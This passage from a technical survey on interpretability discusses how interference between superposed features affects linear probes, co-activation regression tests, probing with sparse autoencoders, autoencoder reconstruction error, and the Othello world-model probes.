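In the first network, where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the activation, the sum x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 1.2 × French equals 1 for every question and 0 for everything else. Once the value of French is known, we can also determine from x₂ whether the text contains code, since x₂ depends on both. In the second network, no fixed correction can undo a change of sign.

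In real data, French texts may seldom be questions. The French label would then help the probe even without interference, so the researcher should balance the four combinations of the two features. With a hundred active features instead of two, one label would remove only a small part of the interference, and the gain might be too small to distinguish from noise. A failure of the first probe therefore doesn't rule out interference, but if the second probe then clearly succeeds, that is good evidence that the encoding depends on the other feature.

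Comparing a linear probe with a simpler classifier can also give evidence about interference. The simplest classifier scores a text along the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. A fitted linear probe can do better by turning away from this difference to cancel variation unrelated to the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probes turned far from it. Across 150 probes, the median cosine between the probe vector and the difference was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. These probes apparently do a lot of cancellation, which would fit with interference from other features, but any other variation that the activation entries share would have the same effect.

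## Testing whether errors follow the other active features

Giving a probe the label of a second feature can show whether that feature causes the probe's errors. Co-activation analysis extends this to a list of features, testing whether and how the probe's output depends on which other features are active in the text.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has a linear probe for "Is this text a question?" and wants to know why it errs. The analysis has six steps:

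1. Freeze the probe. Its vector b stays fixed, and the texts that trained it play no further part.
2. Write down the list of other features, such as language, topic and the presence of code, before looking at any errors.
3. Estimate which listed features are active in each of a new set of texts.
4. Regress the probe's output b·x on the question label and the listed features.
5. Use the fitted regression to predict the output on held-out texts. For comparison, refit it after shuffling the feature records among texts with the same label.
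6. Compare each feature's fitted effect with the inner product b·aⱼ, where aⱼ is the representation vector of feature j, estimated from other texts.

Regressing the errors in step 4 can be misleading because the probe's threshold can make features seem to interact when they don't. In the network with "question", "in French" and "contains code", the output of the probe (1, 0) rises by 1 when a text becomes a question, whether or not the text is in French, and French only adds 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe's answer changes from "no" to "yes" for English texts but stays at "yes" for French ones. A regression on the answers would therefore make it look as if French changes how the network encodes questions. Probabilities from a logistic regression have the same problem because they flatten out near 0 and 1.

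The activity estimates in step 3 should come from the text, through annotators or a separate classifier, rather than from the activation being probed. The probe's output is a weighted sum of the activation's d numbers, so any d independent linear readouts of that activation reproduce the output exactly, regardless of how the network stores features. Sparse autoencoder entries have a similar problem. If the autoencoder reconstructs the activation well, its entries also predict b·x well, so a good fit shows only that the reconstruction is good.

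Step 6 can also succeed by arithmetic alone. If each aⱼ is estimated by least-squares regression of every entry of the activation on the features, its dot product with b exactly equals the coefficient from regressing b·x on the same features and texts. The comparison is informative only if the two numbers come from different texts. For example, a researcher can estimate the French vector from statements and use it to predict how much French shifts the probe's output on questions.

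The effects of single features may be too small to measure. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, one co-active feature typically shifts the output by 0.016, while the others together scatter it by about 0.16. Measuring that shift to within a third of its size takes about 1,800 texts with the feature and 1,800 without it. A more sensitive test is to add up the predicted shifts for each text, z₂(b·a₂) + z₃(b·a₃) + …, and regress the output on the label and this sum. If interference is the cause and the estimates are good, the sum's coefficient should be close to 1. If the sum omits features unrelated to the ones it includes, the coefficient stays near 1 but the sum explains less of the scatter.

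### A shift or a changed response

If both explanations can make errors depend on other features, what separates them is the form of the dependence. Take the probed feature z₁ and one other feature z₂, both yes/no. When the network stores both linearly, the probe's output is

b·x = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + other terms

where β₁ is b·a₁ and β₂ is b·a₂. Changing z₁ from 0 to 1 while everything else stays the same raises the output by β₁, whatever the value of z₂. Interference from the second feature moves the output up or down by β₂ and leaves the response to the probed feature unchanged.

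If the encoding of the first feature depends on the second, the activation also contains the term z₁z₂c₁₂ from the earlier formula for pairs of yes/no features. The regression then needs an interaction term:

b·x = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₁₂z₁z₂ + other terms

Here β₁₂ is b·c₁₂. The probed feature changes the output by β₁ when the second feature is absent and by β₁ + β₁₂ when it is present. A researcher can estimate β₁₂ from the average outputs of four groups of texts, one for each combination of the two features being present or absent. The estimate is the effect of z₁ on the average output among texts with the second feature, minus its effect among texts without it.

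The table applies this to three small networks from earlier. The first two rows use the probe vectors (1, 0) and v, and the last uses position on the food axis.

| Network | β₁ | β₂ | β₁₂ | Response without and with the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Question", with "in French" as the second feature | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Truth, with negation as the second feature | 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 and −2 |
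| "Country", with "food" as the second feature | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 and −1 |

In real data β₁₂ will never be exactly zero, so the researcher should report its size relative to β₁, along with its uncertainty. Estimating an interaction also takes more data. Measuring an interaction of 0.016 with the same precision as the single shift requires about 3,600 texts in each of the four groups.

Some of these groups may contain very few examples. Elhage and colleagues found that, in their toy networks, features that tend not to occur together often shared a small subspace. The pairs that overlap most may therefore seldom occur together in natural text. A researcher may have to write texts that contain the missing combinations.

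### "Country" on the food axis

In BlueDot's puzzle network, the linear probe for "country" performs at chance, so its vector points in no useful direction and there is little sense in analysing its output. The regression should instead use the activation itself, entry by entry, or its projection onto a direction that carries the signal, such as the food axis. In the idealised version, with the four groups of texts at −2, −1, +1 and +2, the positions satisfy

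position = −2 + country + 4 × food − 2 × country × food

exactly. Suppose the researcher leaves out the product. If the four groups are equally common, the best fit is

position = −1.5 + 0 × country + 3 × food

The regression with only shifts explains 90% of the variance but gives "country" a coefficient of zero. The whole effect of "country" is in the remaining 10%, and adding the product term recovers it. A regression with only shifts can therefore fit well even when the probed feature has a completely nonlinear encoding.

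*Solving the BlueDot puzzle*, a write-up by another set of participants, tested this product on the real activations. Using only texts about food, they found the direction that separates country texts from the others. They then projected each activation onto that direction and multiplied the result by +1 if the text mentions food and −1 if it doesn't. Linear accuracy for "country" rose from 0.43 to 0.93.

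Food may not be the only feature involved. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* describes the same code as a distance from the centre of a two-dimensional plane. Direction from the centre identifies whether a text mentions food (98.3% accuracy) and its sentiment (98.0%), and country texts lie closer to the centre. A probe restricted to one learned direction classified "country" with 94.7% accuracy, and one restricted to two reached 97.3%. On this description, a country moves the activation towards the centre in a direction that depends on both food and sentiment, so the regression needs a product term for each. Testing only food would detect the dependence but leave some errors unexplained.

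A researcher with neither feature on the list would learn nothing from the regression. A cruder check, which needs no second feature, is to compare the variance of the probe's output in positive and negative texts. If the other active features are unrelated to the probed one, interference adds the same variance to both groups. On the idealised food axis, the variance is 1 among country texts and 4 among the rest. Unequal variance is a reason to look for a missing feature, but it doesn't prove a nonlinear encoding, because positive texts may be more varied.

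### Predicting a model's failures from angles

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related prediction, that a model fails on combinations of concepts whose representation vectors point in similar directions. They based it on compressed sensing, in which noise in the activation makes features harder to recover as the cosines between their directions grow.

They measure this overlap with a score called compositional interference. For a combination of concepts with a set S of n relevant feature directions, the score is

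CI = the largest value, over the features i in S, of (1/n) × the sum over j in S of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The printed sum includes each direction's cosine with itself, which is 1, so two concepts at right angles score 0.5 and two with a cosine of 0.6 score 0.8. The score requires only activations for the separate concepts, so a researcher can rank combinations without running the model on those combinations.

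Raw activations also contain large components that reflect the type of prompt or task, and these can dominate the angles. Lu and colleagues therefore group the activations into clusters of similar prompts and subtract each cluster's average before computing cosines.

Their controlled experiment used SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained 24 small Transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. The table shows six of these models. A negative correlation means that the model fails more often on commands with higher interference.

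| Dimensions | Commands in training | Accuracy | Correlation between interference and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 16.9% | −0.067 |
| 12 | 4% | 70.3% | −0.283 |
| 64 | 4% | 79.2% | −0.219 |
| 64 | 16% | 98.5% | −0.139 |
| 12 | 80% | 99.6% | +0.051 |
| 64 | 80% | 99.9% | −0.042 |

The correlation was negative for 21 of the 24 models, and the three exceptions were all at least 99.5% accurate. Even the strongest correlation, −0.283, corresponds to about 8% of the variance in whether an answer is correct. The trend was weaker for the shortest commands, where many failures were confusions about the operator, such as three jumps for "jump twice".

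They then tested Llama-3.2-3B on questions that need two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions where the model could answer each half separately, and computed the score from the activations for the two halves. After they binned the questions by score, the correlation between a bin's interference and its accuracy was −0.855. Averaging within bins removes most of the variation between individual questions, so this correlation isn't comparable with the SCAN correlations and doesn't show that the score predicts single failures that well.

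For the multilingual test, Lu and colleagues represented each fact by the activation for its English prompt, and each language by a subspace fitted to 8,000 samples of text. Within each language, the model was less accurate on facts whose English representation overlapped more with that language's subspace. Ranking facts by this overlap predicted failures better than the baseline, the model's overall failure rate, in every language they tested.

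These results concern the model's answers, and Lu and colleagues did not measure any probe's error. The score also differs from a probe's interference because it uses cosines between representation vectors, while a probe vector can be rotated away from an overlapping feature. It also takes absolute values, so an overlap that helps counts the same as one that hurts. In SCAN, models trained on more of the commands had more nearly orthogonal concepts and were more accurate, but the overlap may not have caused the failures, since too little training on a combination could cause both.

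A model may also succeed where a linear probe errs. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from the argument that a network computing with superposed features has to correct the interference between them, and so must respond to feature directions differently from other directions. The paper describes the response to a perturbation by an exponent p. With p = 2, a network can't favour more directions than it has dimensions. As p grows, the largest feature projection increasingly determines the response, which suppresses interference from the rest. The paper's estimates of p are probably too low because the candidate feature directions are imperfect. In a toy model, the estimate fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from the true ones. If networks do make such corrections, the interference in a probe's output may not affect the model's answer.

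Lu and colleagues' design would suit probes well. A researcher could compute b·aⱼ for many features, predict which combinations will push the probe's output across its threshold, and only then collect texts with those combinations.

### Overlap that helps the readout

Interference can also reduce a probe's errors, as an invented probe for "Christmas" shows. Its output is the sum of 0.4 for Christmas, 0.3 for December and 0.3 for shopping, and its threshold is 0.5. A text about Christmas in December scores 0.7, which is above the threshold only because December adds 0.3. A text about Christmas in July scores 0.4, which is a miss, and a text about December shopping without Christmas scores 0.6, which is a false alarm. In these examples, the probe errs when zero or two overlapping features are active but not when one is, so the number of active overlapping features would predict its errors badly.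 Regressing the probe's output on the active features still works, because each feature adds a fixed amount.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found this arrangement in networks trained on real text statistics. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on these records. Each word is a feature, so the complete list of features is known.

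The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent direction. The network reconstructed it with an R² near zero when it was the only active word, but above 0.5 in real chunks. For 81% of the chunks containing "Beatles", the reconstruction was better in context than alone. Related words supplied positive interference, and the ReLU with a negative bias removed most of the resulting false alarms. A linear probe has a threshold but no such ReLU stage between the features, so it can benefit from the same interference while removing fewer of the false alarms.

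The representations of the twelve months overlapped, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. With 800 dimensions, the researchers classed the 522 most frequent words as linearly readable, using an R² cutoff of 0.5, and 4,073 others as recoverable only by a nonlinear decoder.

Because interference can be constructive, more overlap therefore does not always mean more error. A probe can rely almost entirely on other features and still perform well on ordinary text. According to the paper, the alignment comes from correlations in the training data and becomes imperfect when the test data have different correlations. Co-activation analysis can reveal this reliance on other features before it causes errors, if the researcher runs it on the probe's correct answers as well as its mistakes.

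### Exclusive-or combinations that a linear probe can read

Language models seem to have many interactions between unrelated features, which makes the interaction test less clean. The evidence comes from the exclusive or of two yes/no features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. It equals z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, so a linear probe can read it reliably only if the product z₁z₂ has its own effect on the activation, meaning c₁₂ isn't zero.

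One experiment on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B used true and false statements about where cities are, half of them negated. Half the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Linear probes trained on the activations at the final full stop had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every exclusive or (XOR) tested. One was "begins with Alice or contains a negation, but not both", which seems unlikely to be useful for predicting text.

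A replication attempt with a different model and different data got weaker results, with linear probes exceeding 90% accuracy on the separate features but reaching at most 75% on their exclusive or. A plain "or" matches the exclusive or in three of the four combinations, so reaching 75% does not require any interaction between the features.

Researchers disagree about why probes can read these combinations. One proposal is that the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, perhaps because both rely on the same attention heads, which move information between tokens. A probe can detect this difference as long as it is systematic. Another proposal is that the network computes many combinations early because it isn't yet clear which will be useful. A third is that a probe adds up weak signals from many features that are each slightly related to the conjunction.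 The LLaMA experimenter thought chance was an unlikely explanation after repeating the probes on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. Others found that probes could read exclusive ors from small random networks, so the architecture may contribute.

A network with many features can't make every exclusive or of them linearly separable, including those of three or more features. Forster's theorem on the sign rank of matrices implies that doing so for n features takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, so 4,096 dimensions are enough for at most 24 features. Exclusive ors of pairs alone need far fewer dimensions.

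How much does a readable exclusive or harm an ordinary probe? Write the two features as +1 or −1 and suppose the activation is

x = z₁u + z₂v + s·z₁z₂w

where u, v and w are at right angles and have length 1, and s is the relative strength of the interaction. A researcher trains a probe for z₁ on texts where z₂ is always −1. In those texts the activation is z₁(u − s·w) − v, so the probe vector points along u − s·w. Its response to z₁ is proportional to 1 + s² in texts like the training ones and 1 − s² in texts where z₂ is +1.

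With s = 1, the response vanishes on the new texts and the probe performs at chance. With s = 0.3, the responses are 1.09 and 0.91, and the probe performs almost as well as before. Experiments suggest that s is usually small. In LLaMA's activations, the negation feature appeared along the first principal component and the Alice feature along the third, while their exclusive or became visible only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but probes transferred less well from plain to negated statements.

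If the training texts contain both values of z₂ equally often, the probe vector points along u and the interaction does not affect its output. A probe can therefore make no errors even when c₁₂ is nonzero in the activation. To attribute a probe's errors to the interaction, a researcher has to show that b·c₁₂ is large enough to push texts across the threshold.

### Confounds

A probe can depend on another feature because of its training data rather than crowding. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples may contain other factors that co-occur in them. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* found that when two features are correlated in the training data, classifiers usually learn the stronger one. If most French texts in the training set are questions, the probe gains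 accuracy by adding some of the French direction, and it will then call French statements questions. Co-activation analysis will correctly show that French shifts the probe's output by a fixed amount, even though the network may have plenty of room for both features.

The remedy is to refit the probe on data in which French is equally common among questions and statements. If the shift disappears, the correlation caused the original error. If it remains, probably no linear probe on this network can avoid it without picking up other interference. Correlated features can also be impossible to separate, as in some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, where they merged into a single feature.

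Errors in the activity estimates usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If half the texts are French and a classifier mislabels 10% of the French texts and 10% of the others, the fitted French shift is 0.8 times the true shift. Any interaction with French shrinks by the same factor.

The damage is worse when the mistakes depend on the probed feature, because they can create an interaction. Sparse autoencoders make such mistakes. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* gives the standard example, an entry for words starting with s that does not fire on "short", and warns that an entry for deception might have similar hidden exceptions. Suppose an entry for French fires on every French statement but on only half of the French questions, and the true shift is 0.6 in both. If the four combinations of language and sentence type are equally common, the fitted shift is 0.6 among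 statements and 0.4 among questions. The missed questions produce an interaction of −0.2 even though the network's storage is purely linear. The remedy is to check the activity estimates separately in the positive and negative texts.

A missing feature can look like a nonlinear encoding. Suppose the list contains "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", and the network also stores "the basketball player Michael Jordan" along its own direction a₃. In ordinary text, this feature is active almost exactly when the first two are. If the researcher omits it, the regression gives an interaction of b·a₃ for the two names. Adding it removes the interaction. To distinguish a missing feature from a nonlinear encoding, the researcher needs texts that contain both names but aren't about the player, such as texts about a different Michael Jordan. If the network stores the player as a separate feature,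 that feature should be inactive in these texts, and the interaction should vanish.

Often no such texts exist. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that, for one compound word, the summed activations of just three neurons separated the target almost perfectly from the other observed combinations of its tokens. They interpreted this as superposition. Shi and colleagues note that the test rules out one alternative, in which each neuron responds to any of several separate features, but the neurons could still represent conjunctions of finer features.

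### The nearest published regression

No published study appears to have regressed a linear probe's errors on the other active features in a language model. In the closest study, *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) analysed the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder instead.

Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's error from its active features. The second model has a linear part, in which each feature adds a fixed vector, and a part built from products of pairs of features. Together, the two parts cut the error on validation data by 23.4%. The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction by size, and the products made up 4.5%.

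The split resembles the additive-versus-interaction test. The relative sizes of the two parts are only weak evidence for fixed shifts, because a small correction can matter more to the network's output than a large one. In a version that trained both parts together with the autoencoder, Claflin also measured how far the output distribution diverged when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The linear part alone reduced this divergence by 50.9% and the products alone by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

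However, the linear gains may come from correcting directions that the autoencoder learned badly or restoring features that it dropped, rather than from removing interference. The products may also be too few or too coarse to capture an encoding like the one for "country", because the model uses only 300 numbers to describe each feature's interactions with all the others. The fit also has the circularity that step 3 is meant to avoid, because the activity estimates come from the same activation as the error.

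## Readouts and leftover error in sparse autoencoders

If interference causes a linear probe's errors, a probe that reads features after they have been separated should make fewer errors. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for separating features, and a researcher can fit a probe to an autoencoder's latent activations instead of the raw activation.

A linear probe on a sparse autoencoder's entries is a nonlinear probe of the original activation, because each entry is a weighted sum of the activation with small or negative results set to zero. An MLP probe also takes a weighted sum of such units, but it has to learn them from a few thousand labelled texts, while the autoencoder has already learned its entries from millions of unlabelled activations. For example, if the entry for French is exactly zero on English texts, a probe for questions can use it to subtract the interference from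 French only where it occurs.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no datasets. The tasks included whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a headline made the front page. Most of the results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on the last-token activations of up to 1,024 texts and scored the probes by AUC.

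To build an autoencoder probe, they ran the training activations through a published autoencoder with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million entries. They kept the 16 or 128 entries whose average values differed most between positive and negative texts, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

They compared this with five methods on the raw activations. Two are linear: logistic regression, and logistic regression on the largest principal components. Three are nonlinear: nearest neighbours, an ensemble of decision trees (XGBoost), and an MLP. Plain logistic regression was most often the best of the five, so the study usually found no linear-nonlinear gap. But an MLP with at most 64 units per layer, trained on about a thousand examples, could easily miss a nonlinear code.

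A large collection of probes will beat any baseline on some datasets by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset as a researcher would have to, without seeing the test data. They picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with only the five baselines available and once with autoencoder probes as well. When autoencoder probes were available, they picked one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

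They then tried four harder conditions, in which they expected ready-made concepts to help most.

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without autoencoder probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without autoencoder probes | No meaningful gain |
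| Label noise | Up to half the training labels corrupted | Logistic regression against one autoencoder probe | Autoencoder probe worse on average |
| Shifted test texts | Eight datasets, with changes such as translated prompts or altered names | Logistic regression against one autoencoder probe | Autoencoder probe often worse |

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage on one dataset for autoencoder probes that used each entry's maximum over a text's tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the maximum in the same way, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also combine tokens, using learned weights. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so they rest on few cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against blaming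 pooling alone for the disagreements between studies, which also differ in their classifiers, baselines and choice of entries.

### Little interference or a poor dictionary

These results may mean that interference is not what limits the probes. In the earlier calculation, with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, a simple probe reached an AUC above 0.9999. If Gemma resembles that example, an autoencoder has almost no interference error to remove, and the probes err for other reasons.

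Bad labels are one such reason. On the grammar dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder latent for ungrammatical text was often right where the label was wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from the label on 25% of a sample of 1,000 examples, compared with 13% when the dataset's creators had checked the labels with native speakers. On the examples where the vote and the label differed, the single latent did better than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

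The other reading is that interference matters but the dictionaries are not good enough to remove it. The study also contains some evidence for this. An entry that seemed to stand for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts, but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It did not respond to the French phrase, so the dictionary had learned the English words rather than the concept.

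A chess-playing network allows a cleaner comparison because researchers know which board properties to look for. According to Shi and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that linear probes scored 0.98 on these properties, while the best sparse autoencoder dictionaries scored 0.48. The properties were evidently linearly accessible in the network, and the autoencoders missed about half of this information.

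The two readings are compatible, and both hold in artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations by summing the directions of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a parent feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Linear probes on these activations had an AUC of 0.9999 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.974. The best autoencoder's F1 was about 0.88. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, which had only 4,096 entries and saw no labels. Still, it shows that autoencoders can trail probes, as Kantamneni and colleagues found, even when every feature is stored linearly, so their result isn't evidence of nonlinear encoding.

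### Telling the two readings apart

The easiest check is whether the dictionary kept the concept. A researcher fits the same linear probe to the raw activation and to the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the score is much lower on the reconstruction, the dictionary has lost the concept, and a failed autoencoder probe is not evidence for or against interference.

A sparse autoencoder can easily lose a concept this way. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the training objective, squared reconstruction error, rewards a dictionary for capturing large displacements of the activation, not for keeping a target predictable. Ignoring a rare feature, like those with a variance of 0.001 in the earlier worked example, adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, but a probe for that feature loses all of its signal.

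If the concept survives, the researcher still has to know whether the autoencoder can separate features at this scale. That calls for a positive control:

1. Add a few thousand artificial sparse features to real activations, until the linear probe's error rises by a known amount.
2. Train a new autoencoder on the altered activations.
3. Measure how much of the added error and how much of the original error the autoencoder probe removes.

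If the probe removes most of the added error and none of the original, interference probably did not cause the original error. If it removes neither, the dictionary is inadequate and the original error remains unexplained. Even the first result would not be conclusive, because real features may be harder to learn than artificial ones.

Newer autoencoder designs have so far improved probing little. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces designs that clearly outperform older ones on SAEBench, a benchmark suite for autoencoders, but improve only marginally on the same 113 datasets. This favours the first reading only if the new dictionaries separate features better, which a good benchmark score does not establish. *Sanity Checks for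 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with core parts frozen at their random starting values remained competitive with fully trained ones when a probe read a concept from a few entries. Shi and colleagues report single-entry scores of 0.69 with frozen parts and 0.72 with full training. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

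An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, and the part it misses might contain the features that probes have trouble reading. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this part directly. Write Sae(x) for the reconstruction of the activation x. The error is then a vector of length d:

e(x) = x − Sae(x)

They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted two linear regressions to 150,000 of them. One predicts the whole error vector as Bx, where B is a d × d matrix. The other predicts the squared length of the error as a·x, a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Both regressions include a constant term.

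On the remaining activations, the regressions worked surprisingly well, predicting about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm according to the paper's summary. Across all the autoencoders, R² ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length. Shi and colleagues caution that the figure for the vector is an average over its d entries, not the share of the total error variance.

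The error could be predictable from the activation if the autoencoder never learned some feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others. The error is then the activation's component along that direction, which a matrix B can extract exactly. The error's length is predictable for a similar reason. If on/off features lie at right angles, each active feature adds a fixed amount, its own squared length, to the squared length of their sum.

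Engels and colleagues subtract the prediction Bx from the error and call the remainder nonlinear error. As dictionaries grew, with the average number of active entries held fixed, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and shrank a little in other layers. The linearly predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries learn features that smaller ones omit.

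Shi and colleagues give a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. By that formula, the autoencoders leave about 31% of the activation's variance unexplained with 16,000 entries, 22% with a million, and 18.6% as the number of entries grows without limit. The last figure is an extrapolation beyond any autoencoder they tested.

### Why nonlinear error is not nonlinear encoding

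The regression does not show that the constant remainder consists of nonlinearly encoded features, which a dictionary of directions cannot capture. Its R² measures how well the activation predicts the error, whereas linear encoding concerns how the activation depends on the features. Four small cases show that R² can be high when features are encoded nonlinearly and low when they are encoded linearly.

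| What the network does | What the autoencoder does | Share of the error that Bx predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stores one feature along one direction, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Reports values below 0.5 as zero and the rest exactly | 20% |
| Stores far more features than dimensions, along random directions | Misses features that carry 30% of the variance and reads the rest perfectly | 30% |
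| Stores one feature along its own direction, at right angles to the others | Misses it | 100% |
| Encodes "country" as distance from the centre of the food axis, at right angles to everything else | Misses the whole axis | 100% |

In the top row, the encoder's threshold causes the error. The error equals the feature's value up to 0.5 and is zero above that, so a straight line fits it badly. Four-fifths of the error counts as nonlinear, although the network has only one feature and stores it in the simplest possible way. Many published autoencoders apply a threshold like this.

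In the second row, the encoder makes no mistakes, and superposition causes the remainder. With random directions, missing and learned features are mixed in the same proportion along every axis of the activation, so the best linear prediction of the missing part is 0.3 times the activation, which explains 30% of the error. In general, if the autoencoder misses a share q of the variance, the remainder is q(1 − q) of the total variance, which is greatest when q is one half.

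This calculation probably explains a result that puzzled Engels and colleagues. They built activations from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, left out some of the vectors to imitate an autoencoder, and ran their regression. They expected no remainder, since every feature was linear and they had added no noise. Instead, they found a remainder, which was largest when they left out an intermediate number of features. They suspected that random vectors lack the structure of real activations, which is also true. For the Gemma autoencoder with 16,000 entries, Bx predicted about half of the error, more than the 31% this calculation allows, so the features the autoencoder missed must be more concentrated along some axes than random directions would be.

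The bottom row shows the opposite mismatch. A clearly nonlinear code gives an entirely linear error, because the matrix only has to copy the food axis, without detecting which texts mention a country.

Engels and colleagues model a sparse autoencoder's error as the sum of three parts: features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and error that the autoencoder introduces while approximating the features it has learned. They suggest that the linearly predictable error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, and that the rest is mostly introduced error. Nonlinear features, if there are any, would belong to the dense component.

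To check that the regression can tell these parts apart, they ran an autoencoder on its own reconstructions, where they knew every direction, and added controlled amounts of noise. Noise added to the activation correlated at 0.98 with their estimate of the dense component, and noise added to the reconstruction correlated at 0.90 with their estimate of introduced error. So the method works when activations resemble an autoencoder's output, but not when they are sums of random vectors. It is unclear which of these cases real activations resemble more.

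### Tests on the two parts of the error

Engels and colleagues also examined whether the two parts behave differently in practice.

| Test | Linearly predictable part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Predict its squared length from the activation | Works well | Works notably less well |
| Train a new autoencoder on it | Leaves 54% of the variance unexplained | Leaves 59% unexplained |
| Describe the new entries in words and predict when they fire | About 5 percentage points better | About 5 percentage points worse |
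| Add it back to the reconstruction and run the model | Restores performance roughly in proportion to its size | Restores performance roughly in proportion to its size |

The differences are all in the same direction but modest. An autoencoder trained on the remainder did only slightly worse than one trained on the predictable part, so the remainder may still contain ordinary features. The bottom row shows that the model's predictions also depend on the remainder. This doesn't show that the remainder contains unknown concepts, since restoring any missing part brings the activation closer to what later layers normally receive.

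If the encoder causes the remainder, a better encoder should shrink it. Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the entries that best rebuild each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the remainder hardly changed. They suggest the search fixed easy linear errors, such as entries that are systematically too small. The result is evidence against a simple encoder fault. It is not evidence against faulty directions or the crowding in the second row of the earlier table, because a new encoder fixes neither.

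A stronger encoder can also reduce reconstruction error without separating the features better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders that pick dictionary entries one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. On their artificial activations, these autoencoders used interference between the true features to improve the reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

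*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the regression on autoencoders trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller than those of general-purpose autoencoders, and the regression predicted a smaller share of them. This supports the idea that the predictable part consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned, since a dictionary devoted to one subject has room for more of that subject's features. The paper also describes the unpredicted part as fundamentally nonlinear, which doesn't follow from the regression.

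Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator could supply a baseline for leftover error. Every feature in it is linear, so nonlinear encoding can't cause the error left by an autoencoder trained on its activations. Leftover error in Gemma would be a reason to suspect nonlinear encoding only if it were clearly larger than this baseline and the generator matched Gemma's degree of superposition.

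## Network features whose encoding has been traced

For a few features, researchers have gone beyond comparing probes and worked out how the network stores them. They usually edit the activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposed encoding is correct. In most of these cases, they had to revise the first diagnosis.

### Squares on an Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations only on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. They probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probe was right at most 80% of the time, while an MLP probe was right 98.3% of the time.

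The gap between the MLP and the linear probe passed the usual checks. On a copy of the network with random weights, the MLP beat the linear probe by only one to three points. The researchers also used gradient descent to edit activations until the MLP decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves then largely matched the new board. They concluded that the representation was nonlinear.

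In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player. The table gives probe accuracy at three of the eight layers, numbered from 0.

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
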